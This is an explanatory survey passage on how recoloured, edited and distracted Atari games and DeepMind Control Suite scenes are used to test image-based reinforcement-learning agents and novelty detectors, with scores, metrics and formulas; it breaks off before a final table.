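# Visual distractors and pixel changes as tests of novelty detection in image-based agents

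## What it means to change the image and leave the task alone

An image-based agent is a program that chooses its actions from pictures, such as video game screens or a robot's camera images. It must work out everything it needs from the pixels, including where objects are and how fast they move. It learns to do this by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task repeatedly and shifts towards the actions that earned reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on images.

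Researchers test these agents by recolouring objects, replacing the background, moving the camera or adding noise to the image. Most want to know whether the agent still performs well. A smaller group adds a novelty detector, a second program that should raise an alarm when the agent's surroundings have changed, and checks whether it does. The two groups often use the same edited games and simulators, so it is easy to mistake an agent's score under a new background for evidence about a detector. A Prompt alarm is also not evidence that the agent was performing badly.

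Many of the cases come from two collections of tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a software interface to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated bodies, such as a pole on a cart, a walker and a humanoid, that an agent has to balance or move. Its users mostly give the agent positions, velocities and orientations, but the suite can also supply camera images.

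### States, images and rewards

The usual description of an image-based agent's situation is a partially observable Markov decision process. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, write it as

M = (S, A, T, r, Ω, O, γ).

S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition rule T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The reward function r awards points. The agent receives an image from the set O of possible images, never the state itself, and the observation function Ω determines which image goes with which state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less than early ones.

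At each step, the environment is in state sₜ, and Ω turns that state into an image xₜ. The policy picks an action aₜ based on xₜ and whatever it has kept of earlier images. T then moves the environment to sₜ₊₁, and r gives the reward. J(π, M) is the average discounted total reward that a policy π collects, and J*(M) is the highest such average that any policy could achieve from the images alone.

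A purely visual edit swaps Ω for some other function Ω′ and so turns M into a new process M′. People who then call the task unchanged may mean any of three things:

- The rules and rewards are the same. S, A, T, r and γ are as they were.
- The images still hold what an agent needs in order to act well, so J*(M′) = J*(M).
- This trained policy still scores as well as it did, so J(π, M′) = J(π, M), apart from the luck of individual games.

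Appearance-only and information-removing changes both keep the rules and rewards. An appearance-only change still shows everything the agent needs, while an information-removing change hides some of it. A change is harmless to a particular trained policy if that policy's score stays the same, so the same edit can be harmless to one agent and greatly lower another's score.

The literature does not always make these distinctions. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) divide anomalies into "sensory" ones, which change what the agent observes but not the dynamics, and "semantic" ones, which change the dynamics. They note that some sensory anomalies make a fully observable task partially observable. But their scheme still classes both a new coat of paint and a smudge over half the lens as sensory, although an agent can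 in principle recover completely only from the paint.

### Three edits to a road-crossing game

The Atari game Freeway shows how much the three meanings can differ. The player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic. According to *JAXtari* (2026), an easily modified version of the Arcade Learning Environment, each crossing earns a point and a collision sends the chicken back towards the start. The agent can go up, go down or do nothing. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the game's input as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and its rewards as exceptionally sparse, since only a completed crossing earns a reward.

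The hidden state includes the position and speed of every car. A single frame shows the positions but not the speeds, which is one reason Atari agents commonly receive the last four frames together. These frames are commonly converted to grey and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, so painting a car black only makes it darker in the agent's input.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the original games by overwriting the console's working memory while they run, because their source code is not public. Freeway stores the colours of its cars in memory cells 77 to 86, and setting those cells to zero turns every car black. Separate cells, 33 to 43, control how the cars move. Repainting the cars does not change the traffic or the scoring, so colour can safely be treated as part of the observation function, even though it is stored in memory and could be counted as part of the state.

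Black cars thus change only the game's appearance. The rules and rewards stay the same, and there is good evidence that the images still contain what an agent needs. Delfosse and colleagues used PPO, a common learning algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, to train agents on a version of Freeway in which all cars have one colour. These agents scored 32.7 points on that version, compared with 31.4 for agents trained and tested on the original. Human players, who had practised on the original, averaged 21.7 points on it and 29.3 on the single-coloured version. The human averages may rest on as few as three people, and part of the rise could be due to practice, but they also suggest that the images lost nothing essential.

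PPO agents trained only on the ordinary cars scored 24.6 with single-coloured cars, down from 31.4. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a larger comparison, with agents from six learning algorithms and 30 games per agent and version. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the games, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets, and the losses are calculated from these averages.

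| Learning algorithm | Original Freeway | All cars black | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 (16–33) | 10 (7–13) | 63% |
| C51 | 32 (31–32) | 18 (16–20) | 44% |
| MDQN | 34 (33–34) | 25 (24–26) | 26% |
| i-DQN | 33 (33–33) | 26 (24–29) | 21% |
| PPO | 31 (30–31) | 25 (23–26) | 19% |
| IMPALA | 33 (33–33) | 28 (27–29) | 15% |

The two intervals don't overlap in any row, so the black cars harmed all six agents, though the size of the damage varied by a factor of four. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that first convert the picture into a set of objects with positions and sizes, and found them insensitive to changes of colour. Black cars should therefore do little or no harm to such agents.

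Zollicoffer and colleagues made the cars invisible but kept them moving. The rules are the same and the chicken still gets knocked back, but the image no longer shows what hit it. This is an information-removing change. An agent with a long memory might get by for a while if it recalled where each car was when the cars vanished and how fast each one was going, but it could correct its errors only by being hit. The edit would not affect an agent that had learned to press "up" at every step, whatever the traffic, which would score equally poorly with the cars visible or invisible.

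Freezing the cars in place does the opposite. The image shows everything, and the game looks trivial to a human. But T has changed, because cars that used to move now stand still, so the edit is no longer purely visual. Blüml and colleagues found that with all cars stopped, the C51 agents fell from 32 points to 0 and the PPO agents from 31 to about 8, while the IMPALA agents rose slightly from 33 to 35. They attribute such failures to shortcuts, habits that work in the training game for the wrong reasons. Some of the agents may have learned to wait for a car to pass and kept waiting. This is the only one of the three edits that changes the rules, yet it did not hurt the IMPALA agents.

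So none of the three meanings implies the others. The evidence here is also all about agents. Delfosse and colleagues mention that their edited games could test novelty detection, but they used them to find out what trained agents had failed to learn.

### How a detector raises an alarm

Zollicoffer and colleagues define a novelty as a lasting change in what the agent observes or in how its environment behaves, for which training did not prepare the agent. A sensor glitch that lasts a single frame does not count. A detector computes a novelty score at each step or for each episode (one complete run of the task) and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One common source of the score is a world model, a learned model that predicts the next observation or internal state from the agent's history and actions. The larger the prediction error, the higher the score.

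An invented example with nine games of Freeway is enough to define three measures of how well a detector works. In five games nothing changes, and the highest novelty scores, one per game, are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. In the other four the cars turn black at step 100, and the highest scores are 5, 6, 7 and 9.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair a changed game with an unchanged one. The changed game scores higher in 17 of them. In the other three, the unchanged game that reached 8 beats the changed games that reached 5, 6 and 7. The AUC is therefore 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

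The false-positive rate is the share of unchanged cases on which the detector raises an alarm. With a threshold of 4.5, the detector catches all four changed games and raises one alarm in the five unchanged ones, a rate of 0.2. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses three of the four changed games. The AUC is 0.85 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on AUC alone, since it measures how well the detector ranks cases, while an agent in the middle of a task has to make a decision.

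Detection delay is the number of steps between when the change first becomes observable and the alarm. If the change becomes observable at step 100 in the four changed games and the alarms come at steps 101, 103, 104 and 112, the delays are 1, 3, 4 and 12, and the average is 5. Changes that never trigger an alarm need a conventional value, and Nasvytis and colleagues use the maximum episode length. Reducing the delay tends to increase the false-positive rate, so neither figure means much alone. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at every step has no delay, but it also raises a false alarm at every step before the change.

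Someone also has to choose the threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues run their detector on unchanged episodes held out of training, record the peak of a running total of scores in each, and set the threshold so that only a target share of these peaks, 1 percent in their experiments, exceeds it. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to hand-set thresholds in general because tuning one requires some idea of which changes are coming, and a novelty is by definition unforeseen. A threshold set only on unchanged episodes mostly avoids that objection. It fixes the false-alarm rate in advance but doesn't determine how many real changes the detector will miss.

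### What the alarm is for

An agent has a novelty detector so that it can respond when its policy may no longer be reliable. The simplest response is to stop. Zollicoffer and colleagues have in mind robots, or agents that deal with people or financial systems, where running an outdated policy could be dangerous. Once the agent has stopped, an operator works out how to retrain it. Another response is to hand control to something simpler and safer. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that parks itself at the side of the road. An agent could also pause and ask a person whether to go on. All of these responses have drawbacks. A car that pulls over at every unfamiliar billboard is of little use, and an operator who gets too many needless calls may stop answering them.

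Watching for a drop in reward can reveal a problem too late. In Freeway the agent earns nothing until it completes a crossing, so for some time a run of collisions produces the same reward as a slow but normal crossing. Zollicoffer and colleagues reject reward monitoring because the harm may be past repair by the time the drop is visible. A detector that works from images can respond within a step or two, but it responds to differences in the images and may be unable to tell whether they matter to the policy.

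Whether an alarm at black cars is a success or a false alarm depends on which changes the detector should flag. Zollicoffer and colleagues count black, invisible and frozen cars alike as novelties, and their detector separates all three from normal play almost perfectly. By their definition, the four alarms in the invented example are successes. If an appearance-only change should instead pass without an alarm, the four black-car games belong with the unchanged ones. The detector has then raised five false alarms in nine games, and its false-positive rate at the same threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.56, although its scores are the same. Task-driven detection uses a third criterion, whether the change worsened the agent's performance. By that criterion, an alarm at black cars is right for the DQN agent that dropped from 27 points to 10, and wrong for an agent that reads objects and ignores their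 colour.

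## Atari game modes, difficulty settings and edited games

Many Atari 2600 cartridges held several versions of one game. Players chose a version with one switch on the console and set each player's difficulty with two others. The Arcade Learning Environment at first offered agents only the default version of each game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) presented a new release that gave access to the other modes and difficulty settings. Researchers call each combination of mode and difficulty a flavour. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) count 414 flavours across the 48 games that have more than one, an average of about 8.6 per game.

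The flavours are appealing partly because game designers made them decades ago to entertain people, not for research, so they can't favour a particular algorithm. They also stay close to the default game because the console's limited hardware allowed only small changes.

The original console had no source of randomness, so the same button presses always produced the same game. An agent could score well by memorising a sequence of presses and ignoring the screen, and changing the game's appearance would not lower its score. To disrupt memorised sequences, the new release also added "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action at random moments instead of carrying out the new one.

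### What the flavours change

Farebrother and colleagues worked with 13 flavours of four games, including the default for each game and nine others. They wanted to study agents that face similar dynamics but different observations, yet none of the nine changes only the game's appearance.

In Freeway, mode 1 turns some of the cars into buses, adds vehicles to some lanes and makes all the vehicles faster. At difficulty 1, a collision sends the chicken back to the start instead of down one lane. Strictly, this changes the transition rule T and not the reward function r, since a collision moves the chicken without deducting points. The images are the same as at difficulty 0 until the chicken hits something, so even a perfect detector could not detect the change before then.

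In mode 4 of Freeway, vehicles switch between two speeds. Farebrother and colleagues describe it once as mode 1 with varying speeds, and elsewhere as the default game with the same sprites (the small pictures that represent objects) and varying speeds. The second description fits their results better, because agents scored much higher in mode 4 than in mode 1.

Hero is a less obvious case, in which the player explores a cave system to rescue a trapped miner and each rescue leads to a new maze. Mode 1 starts the player at level 5 instead of level 1, and mode 2 starts later still. The rules are the same as in the default game, and an agent good enough to reach level 5 there would see the same maze. But the agents trained in the default flavour reached only level 3 or 4, so level 5 was new to them. An alarm would be correct that the images were unfamiliar, but it would not mean that the game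 had changed.

In Space Invaders, the player controls a ship at the bottom of the screen, below rows of aliens and behind three shields. Mode 1 makes the shields slide from side to side. Difficulty 1 widens the ship, which makes it easier to hit, so T changes here too, along with the ship's appearance. Mode 9 hides the aliens until a shot strikes them. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Mode 12 hides the bricks, which flash briefly when the ball hits them and then disappear.

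Seven of the nine flavours change how objects move, what a collision does or where play begins, and the other two hide objects. A detector that raises an alarm in mode 1 of Freeway could be responding to the bus sprites, the fuller lanes or the higher speeds, and the alarm alone doesn't show which. Flavours can test whether a detector responds to changed rules, but they are poorly suited to testing whether it responds to pixel changes alone.

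### How agents scored in unfamiliar flavours

Farebrother and colleagues used DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015 in which a neural network estimates how many points will follow from each possible action. They trained agents for 50 million frames in the default flavour of each game, then scored them without further training over 100 episodes in each of the other flavours. For comparison, they trained new agents for 50 million frames in each of those flavours. Each score is an average over five training runs.

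| Flavour | What differs from the default | Default-trained agent, default flavour | Default-trained agent, this flavour | Agent trained in this flavour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 1, difficulty 0 | Buses, more vehicles, higher speeds | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, mode 1, difficulty 1 | The same, plus costlier collisions | 31.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, mode 4, difficulty 0 | Vehicles that change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
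| Hero, mode 1 | Start at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Hero, mode 2 | Start at a later level | 9,034 | 34 | 326 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | Hidden bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1, difficulty 0 | Moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1, difficulty 1 | Moving shields, wider ship | 699 | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | Hidden aliens | 699 | 179 | 518 |

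The agents lost at least 40 percent of their score in each of the nine unfamiliar flavours. In most of these, agents trained on that flavour did far better, which suggests that the game was still playable and that the old policy caused the drop.

Freeway's mode 1 is an exception, because agents learned little even when they trained in it. Farebrother and colleagues treat the score from training in a flavour as a theoretical upper bound, but an agent that trains poorly can score well below what is possible. They also report the score from repeating the single best action throughout the game. In mode 1 of Freeway this gives 5.0 points at difficulty 0 and 4.2 at difficulty 1, more than either trained agent achieved. The agent trained in the default flavour scored 0.2. In mode 1 of Hero the best single action scores 76 points, so the default-trained agent's 82 may involve hardly any skill.

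Among agents trained with hidden objects, scores fell more in Space Invaders than in Breakout. Agents trained on Breakout with invisible bricks scored almost as well as agents trained with visible ones (67.6 against 72.5), although the results varied a lot between runs. The paddle and ball are still in view, so an agent can keep returning the ball without seeing the wall. Much of the score that a default-trained agent loses when the bricks are hidden must therefore come from the unfamiliar picture rather than missing information. In Space Invaders, agents trained with invisible aliens scored 518, compared with 699 in the default flavour, which suggests that they lacked information they needed.

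Farebrother and colleagues also tested the default-trained agents every 500,000 frames during training. In mode 1 of Freeway, the agents' scores rose and then fell, even as the agents kept improving in the default flavour. They interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the policy adapted too closely to the traffic it trained on. Whether a change harms an agent can therefore depend on when its training stopped.

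Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and ℓ₂ regularization, which penalises large weights, are standard remedies for overfitting. Together they helped a little in Freeway, where the default-trained agents' scores in mode 1 rose from 0.2 to 5.8 at difficulty 0 and from 0.1 to 4.4 at difficulty 1. But an agent can score about as much by repeating one action, so these agents may only have learned to go up more often. The rise from 15.8 to 20.6 in mode 4 is better evidence of skill, since the best single action scores only 7.5 there. In Breakout the score fell from 43.4 to 31.0.

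Regularization was more useful as preparation for retraining, which an operator might have to do after a justified alarm. In mode 1 of Freeway, agents that started from the regularized policy reached 20.2 points after 10 million further frames and 25.4 after 50 million, while agents trained from scratch reached 7.5 after 100 million. Regularization did not help in mode 2 of Hero, where the retrained agents reached 211 points after 50 million frames, less than the 326 scored by agents trained from scratch.

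These 2018 results cover one algorithm and four games. Farebrother and colleagues tested only agents, not detectors.

### Editing a game while it runs

HackAtari can make a purely visual change to a game by overwriting the console's memory, whereas the flavours don't provide one. It can change almost any property of the game because, as Machado and colleagues note, that memory and the joystick inputs are enough to determine the emulator's next state.

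The hard part of editing a game is finding the right memory cell. Delfosse and colleagues built on earlier maps of which cells hold each object's position, colour and visibility. Some properties are stored in more than one cell. In Pong, cells 21 and 50 both hold the position of the opponent's paddle, but the game recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle.

Some HackAtari edits, such as a new maze, take effect when an episode begins. Others rewrite a memory cell at every step, and these could in principle start mid-game, which an experimenter would need to measure detection delay. HackAtari can also replace the reward function. This doesn't change the images or the dynamics, so a detector that receives only images can't detect it.

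The 2024 release had about 50 edits. A year later, Blüml and colleagues reported more than 224 across more than 33 games. The table groups some of the 2024 edits by what they change.

| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Appearance | Freeway cars in one of nine colours; new colours for either boxer in Boxing; new colours for the paddle or single rows of bricks in Breakout; enemies in Seaquest that change colour each time they cross the screen |
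| Visible information | No radar display in BattleZone; an invisible player in Chopper Command |
| Rules or layout | Stopped or aligned cars in Freeway; a drifting ball in Pong; a one-armed player in Boxing; no barrels in Donkey Kong |
| Rewards | Points for rescuing divers in Seaquest |

A colour edit can change more than a game's appearance. In Frostbite, floating blocks of ice turn from white to blue when the player lands on them, adding a block to an igloo. The colour shows which ice the player has already used, so painting all of it the same could hide important information. In Boxing, the agent controls the white boxer, and one available edit makes the opponent white as well. The background edit in Chopper Command also changes the enemies' colours, so it doesn't isolate one property.

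HackAtari's second way to recolour a game works on any game by swapping colours in the finished image. It doesn't change the console's memory, so only the observation function changes. The method is slow, and Delfosse and colleagues recommend it for testing agents or building stored datasets. For training, they recommend the memory edits.

### Scores after recolouring

Blüml and colleagues used colour edits in several games besides Freeway. They trained agents on the original games for 200 million frames, or collected agents already trained that way, and tested them on the edited games without further training. The table gives each score before and after the edit, again averaged over the middle half of the episodes. No C51 agent was available for River Raid, in which the player flies a jet along a river.

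| Edit | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 |
| River Raid: new colours | 14,030 → 439 | – | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 11,251 → 379 | 15,340 → 234 |

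In Breakout, painting the paddle and ball reduced every algorithm's score by at least 75 percent. Painting the whole wall red changes far more of the picture, but there is no clear sign that it harmed five of the six algorithms, because their confidence intervals before and after the edit overlap. The i-DQN agents' score fell by 60 percent with the red wall.

In Amidar, too, the same edit affected agents very differently. One edit turns the player into a paint roller, and another turns the enemies into pigs. The PPO agents' score fell from 1,052 points in the original game to 271 with the paint roller but rose to 1,313 with the pigs. The i-DQN agents' score fell from 666 in the original to 529 with the paint roller and to 70 with the pigs.

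An agent that acts at random can help check whether an edit is purely visual. It ignores the picture, so a purely visual edit should not affect its score. In River Raid, the random agent averaged 1,534 points before the recolouring and 1,476 after it, a difference well within the margin of error. In Asterix, its score rose from 219 to 2,063 after an edit called "obelix", although the name suggests only a change in appearance. The edit must have changed the scoring or something else in the game, so the IMPALA agents' jump from 3,543 to 240,218 doesn't prove that they played better. A steady score doesn't prove that the rules are the same, however, because a random agent scores almost nothing in Freeway whether the cars are moving or not.

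The random scores also put the River Raid results in perspective. All five trained agents did worse than random play after the recolouring. Blüml and colleagues allow for this in their measure of performance change, which subtracts the random agent's score on each version:

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|.

M and R are the trained and random agents' scores on the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores on the edited game. For PPO in River Raid, the formula gives [(368 − 1,476) − (16,186 − 1,534)] / 14,652, or about −108 percent. Any value below −100 percent means the trained agent scored lower than the random agent on the edited game.

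The agents may have failed on some of these edits because the picture no longer contained everything they needed. Blüml and colleagues converted their PPO agents' images to grey, and two colours that look quite different on a screen can become the same shade of grey. An edit that only changes the game's appearance for a person could therefore remove information for the agent. The best test is to train new agents on the edited version, as Delfosse and colleagues did for Freeway, but Blüml and colleagues trained only on the originals. In Breakout, the red ball probably remained at least partly visible to the IMPALA agents, since they scored 76 points and a random agent scores about 1. There is no similar evidence for Boxing or River Raid.

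People averaged 10.3 points with the red paddle and ball, compared with 8.4 in the original game. But they saw the game in colour, so their scores don't show what remained visible in the grey image. In Boxing, the human averages were close to zero before and after the change, so they are weak evidence either way.

The agents that work with objects did much better. One group received binary masks, which mark where objects are and contain no colour. It scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change, and its River Raid score fell from 7,958 to 7,850. This supports the idea that the rules had not changed and that colour caused the losses. It doesn't show that a program could find the objects in the recoloured image, because the software behind these agents can read object positions from the console's memory, which recolouring doesn't affect. Before the change, the mask agents also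 scored less than half as much as the ordinary PPO agents in River Raid, after 40 million frames of training instead of 200 million.

### Scores after changes to the rules

Other edits change how objects behave but not their colours. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position roughly indicates the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues tested whether agents relied on this by freezing the opponent after each of its shots until the agent returned the ball. Their PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Agents trained on the edited version scored 18.1, so the image still contained all the information needed to win.

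A single image of the frozen paddle looks much like ordinary Pong. The paddle is unusual only in staying still while the ball moves away, so a detector that scores single images would have little evidence of a change. One that compares successive images with a prediction has a better chance. An alarm would be right here, both because the rules have changed and because most agents lose. The IMPALA agents in the larger comparison were affected only slightly, with their score falling from 9 points to 6.

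An agent's score can fall in an edited game partly because the edit removes its main source of points. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her. Removing the monkeys and their coconuts makes the climb safe, and human players improved from 460 points to 2,431, but the PPO agents fell from 13,525 to 0. They had learned to punch monkeys, which earns about 4.5 times as many points as reaching the joey, and the drop shows that they never learned the climb. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents still scored 0 after 10 million frames of training on the safe version.

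Blüml and colleagues tested agents across 17 games and about 30 edits, and every type of agent lost a significant part of its score. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on the properties of objects, were the most robust and lost about 20 percent overall. IMPALA stayed above expert human level on average, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its learning algorithm. However, they describe the PPO agents' architecture inconsistently, as the standard Atari network in one place and an IMPALA-style network in another.

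The comparison with people is also imperfect. The 128 participants whose results counted practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the edited version for 15. They improved markedly in 13 of the 15 games. But they always played the edited version last, when they had more practice, and unlike the agents, they could keep learning as they played. The study therefore shows that people can manage most of the edits, but not that they can do so without adjusting.

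One edit to Space Invaders moves the shields three pixels to the right, a change so slight that people often miss it. In the PPO agents' reduced images, the shift is about a pixel and a half. The edit affects play as well as the image, because shots that the shields used to stop can now get through. The DQN agents fell from 4,173 points to 475, a loss of 89 percent, and even a one-pixel shift brought them down to 1,314. For the PPO and IMPALA agents, the confidence intervals before and after the three-pixel shift overlap.

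The same type of DQN agent showed no clear loss when the entire wall in Breakout turned red. A novelty score that grew with the number of altered pixels would wrongly rank the red wall as the more serious change for these agents.

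## The Distracting Control Suite: colour, background and camera changes of graded strength

Most of the Atari edits are either on or off, so they can show which agents fail when a colour changes, but not how much recolouring an agent can tolerate. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) introduced visual changes of adjustable strength for the simulated bodies of the DeepMind Control Suite. It recolours objects, puts videos behind the body and moves the camera, separately or all at once.

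The original suite keeps the camera view, lighting and background constant, so anything that changes in the picture matters to the task. Unlike a robot in a real building, an agent never has to learn what to ignore. Stone and colleagues wanted to measure how well agents cope with distractors, meaning visual variation that is irrelevant to the task.

The Distracting Control Suite uses six tasks: catching a ball in a cup, swinging up a pole on a cart, running with a cheetah-like body, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with a jointed arm, and walking on two legs. The maximum score for each task is 1,000 points per episode.

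### How the suite alters the scene

At each step, the simulator computes the physics, the suite changes the colours, camera position or background texture, and the simulator then draws the image. Forces, joints and rewards stay the same, so the change affects only the observation function. HackAtari's memory edits don't guarantee this, as the jump in the random agent's score in Asterix showed. An experimenter can also draw the same state with and without the distractor and compare the two images pixel by pixel.

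A number β between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each distractor. For colour, it limits how far each of the red, green and blue values can move from the original value x. At the start of an episode the suite draws

x₀ ~ U(x − β, x + β),

where U means that all values in the range are equally likely. At strength 0.2, a red value of 0.5 becomes something between 0.3 and 0.7. In the static setting the new colours last for the whole episode. In the dynamic setting they drift,

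xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + N(0, 0.03β),

where N is a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.03β. The suite clips any value that strays further than β from the original. At strength 0.2 a typical step is 0.006, too small to notice, but over 100 steps the typical drift is about 0.06.

Four numbers describe the camera's pose: two angles φ and θ that place it around the scene, its distance r, and its roll, which tilts the picture. The strength limits them as follows:

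φ_max = θ_max = roll_max = πβ/2

r_min = r_original × (1 − 0.5β)

r_max = r_original × (1 + 1.5β)

At strength 0.2, the largest angle is π × 0.2/2 = 0.314 radians, or 18 degrees, and the distance ranges from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original. At full strength, the angles reach 90 degrees and the distance ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 times the original. In the cheetah and walker tasks, the suite keeps the camera pointed at the body as it moves. In tasks with a fixed camera, such as the pole on the cart, the camera points at the body's starting position.

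A static camera keeps its starting pose c₀ for the whole episode. A dynamic one also has a velocity, which changes by a small random amount at every step:

vₙ = v₀ + the sum of n random changes

cₙ = c₀ + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

The random changes apply to the camera's velocity, so it moves smoothly instead of jittering. Its top speed is 2β/5, and the random changes have a standard deviation of β/10. For roll, the corresponding values are πβ/50 and πβ/300, so at strength β = 0.2 the picture can tilt by up to 0.72 degrees per step.

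The background has two controls. The first is a weight that blends a video into the original sky:

background = β × video + (1 − β) × sky.

The other control is b, the number of videos in use, from 0 to 60. The videos come from DAVIS 2017, a dataset for research on separating objects from their surroundings in video. For each episode, the suite picks one of the b videos and a starting frame at random. A static background stays on that frame, while a dynamic one plays forwards or backwards and reverses at either end, so there are no sudden cuts. To keep the video visible, the suite makes the floor fully transparent in the reaching task and mostly transparent in three others. It leaves the floor solid in the cheetah and walker tasks, where the agent needs to see it.

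The two controls test a novelty detector in different ways. Raising the weight makes every image less like the training images, while raising b from 4 to 8 adds variety across episodes without making any single image more unusual.

The dynamic setting is also harsher on tasks where the agent repeats each action for more simulation steps. The walker agent chooses a new action every 2 steps and the pole agent every 8. At camera strength 0.2, the picture can therefore tilt 1.4 degrees between consecutive decisions by the walker agent and 5.8 degrees between those by the pole agent. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) adjusts the suite on the grounds that this makes tasks with many repeats disproportionately hard.

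Strong camera changes can remove information from the image as well as alter its appearance, whereas a mild recolouring leaves every shape in view. The walker normally appears from the side, but after a 90-degree camera swing it appears head-on, with one leg in front of the other. At 2.5 times the original distance, the body covers 16 percent of its former area in the image, and a small ball might vanish. The strength setting doesn't indicate where this loss of information begins.

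### Agents trained without distractors

Stone and colleagues trained agents in the plain scene, then added distractors the agents had never seen. They used two learning algorithms. SAC trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good those actions are. QT-Opt learns only the estimates and searches for the action with the highest estimate. They ran each algorithm in a basic version and in two versions, RAD and DrQ, that randomly crop the training images. RAD uses one crop per image, and DrQ averages over two.

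Stone and colleagues trained each agent five times on each task, for 500,000 steps per run, and evaluated it over 100 episodes. Without distractors, SAC's average score across the six tasks was 836 with RAD and 808 with DrQ, and QT-Opt's was 820 with RAD and 801 with DrQ. Without cropping, SAC scored only 265 and QT-Opt 372.

The trained agents were then tested with one distractor at a time, at strengths from 0 to 1. Backgrounds came from all 60 videos. The table shows the strength at which the best methods had lost half their score.

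| Distractor | Strength at half score | What this strength allows |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6 | Each colour value moves by up to 0.6 of its full range |
| Camera | 0.2 | Angles of up to 18 degrees, distance from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original |
| Background | Below 0.1 | Less than a tenth of the background comes from the video |

The three strengths have no common unit, so the table doesn't show that agents are three times as sensitive to the camera as to colour. Still, even a faint background video made the best agents lose more than half their points. The video had a weight of 0.1, so no background pixel could change by more than a tenth of its range.

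The typical colour or camera change is also smaller than the stated strength, because the strength sets the limits of a random draw. At colour strength 0.6 the average shift is 0.3, and some episodes have hardly any. The half-score points are averages over six tasks, and the half-score point for a single task could be quite different.

SAC agents held up better than QT-Opt agents under new colours, although the two had scored about the same in the plain scene. Moving and still distractors seemed to affect the agents equally. This is a little surprising for the camera, since a moving camera makes still objects appear to move and could mislead an agent about speeds. *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024) suggests that camera shaking may interfere with what its agent has learned about motion. However, that agent faced the shaking and a background video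 together, so this is hard to check against Stone and colleagues' separate tests.

Stone and colleagues also trained new agents with each distractor present. Agents trained with background videos did much better than agents seeing the videos for the first time, so the images must still have contained much of the information they needed. Training with a moving camera helped less, and training with colour changes barely helped. It is therefore unclear why colour changes lowered performance. They may have made the task harder to see, or the algorithms may have been poor at learning from varied colours.

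As the number of training videos rose, agents' scores on those videos fell, while their scores on 30 unseen videos rose at first and then levelled off. Agents also learned more from moving cameras and playing videos than from still ones, possibly because they saw a new variation in every frame instead of one per episode.

### All three distractors together

Stone and colleagues combined the three distractors at two levels to make a standard benchmark, and agents now trained with them from the start. The easy level uses 4 background videos and sets the colour and camera changes to strength 0.1, while the medium level uses 8 videos and strength 0.2. The videos fully replace the sky at both levels.

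| Method | No distractors | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

The best method lost more than half of its score even at the easy level. Stone and colleagues added a "blind" benchmark, with the medium settings but the camera facing backwards, to measure how many points an agent can earn without seeing anything useful. Of all the changes in the suite, this one most clearly removes information. At the medium dynamic level, agents with a useful view scored barely higher than the blind ones.

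The combination also lowered the score more than the separate effects would suggest. Suppose one distractor leaves an agent with 80 percent of its score and another leaves it with 90 percent. If they act independently, the two together should leave about 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent. The next table compares the expected and measured results for QT-Opt with RAD, as shares of the score without distractors.

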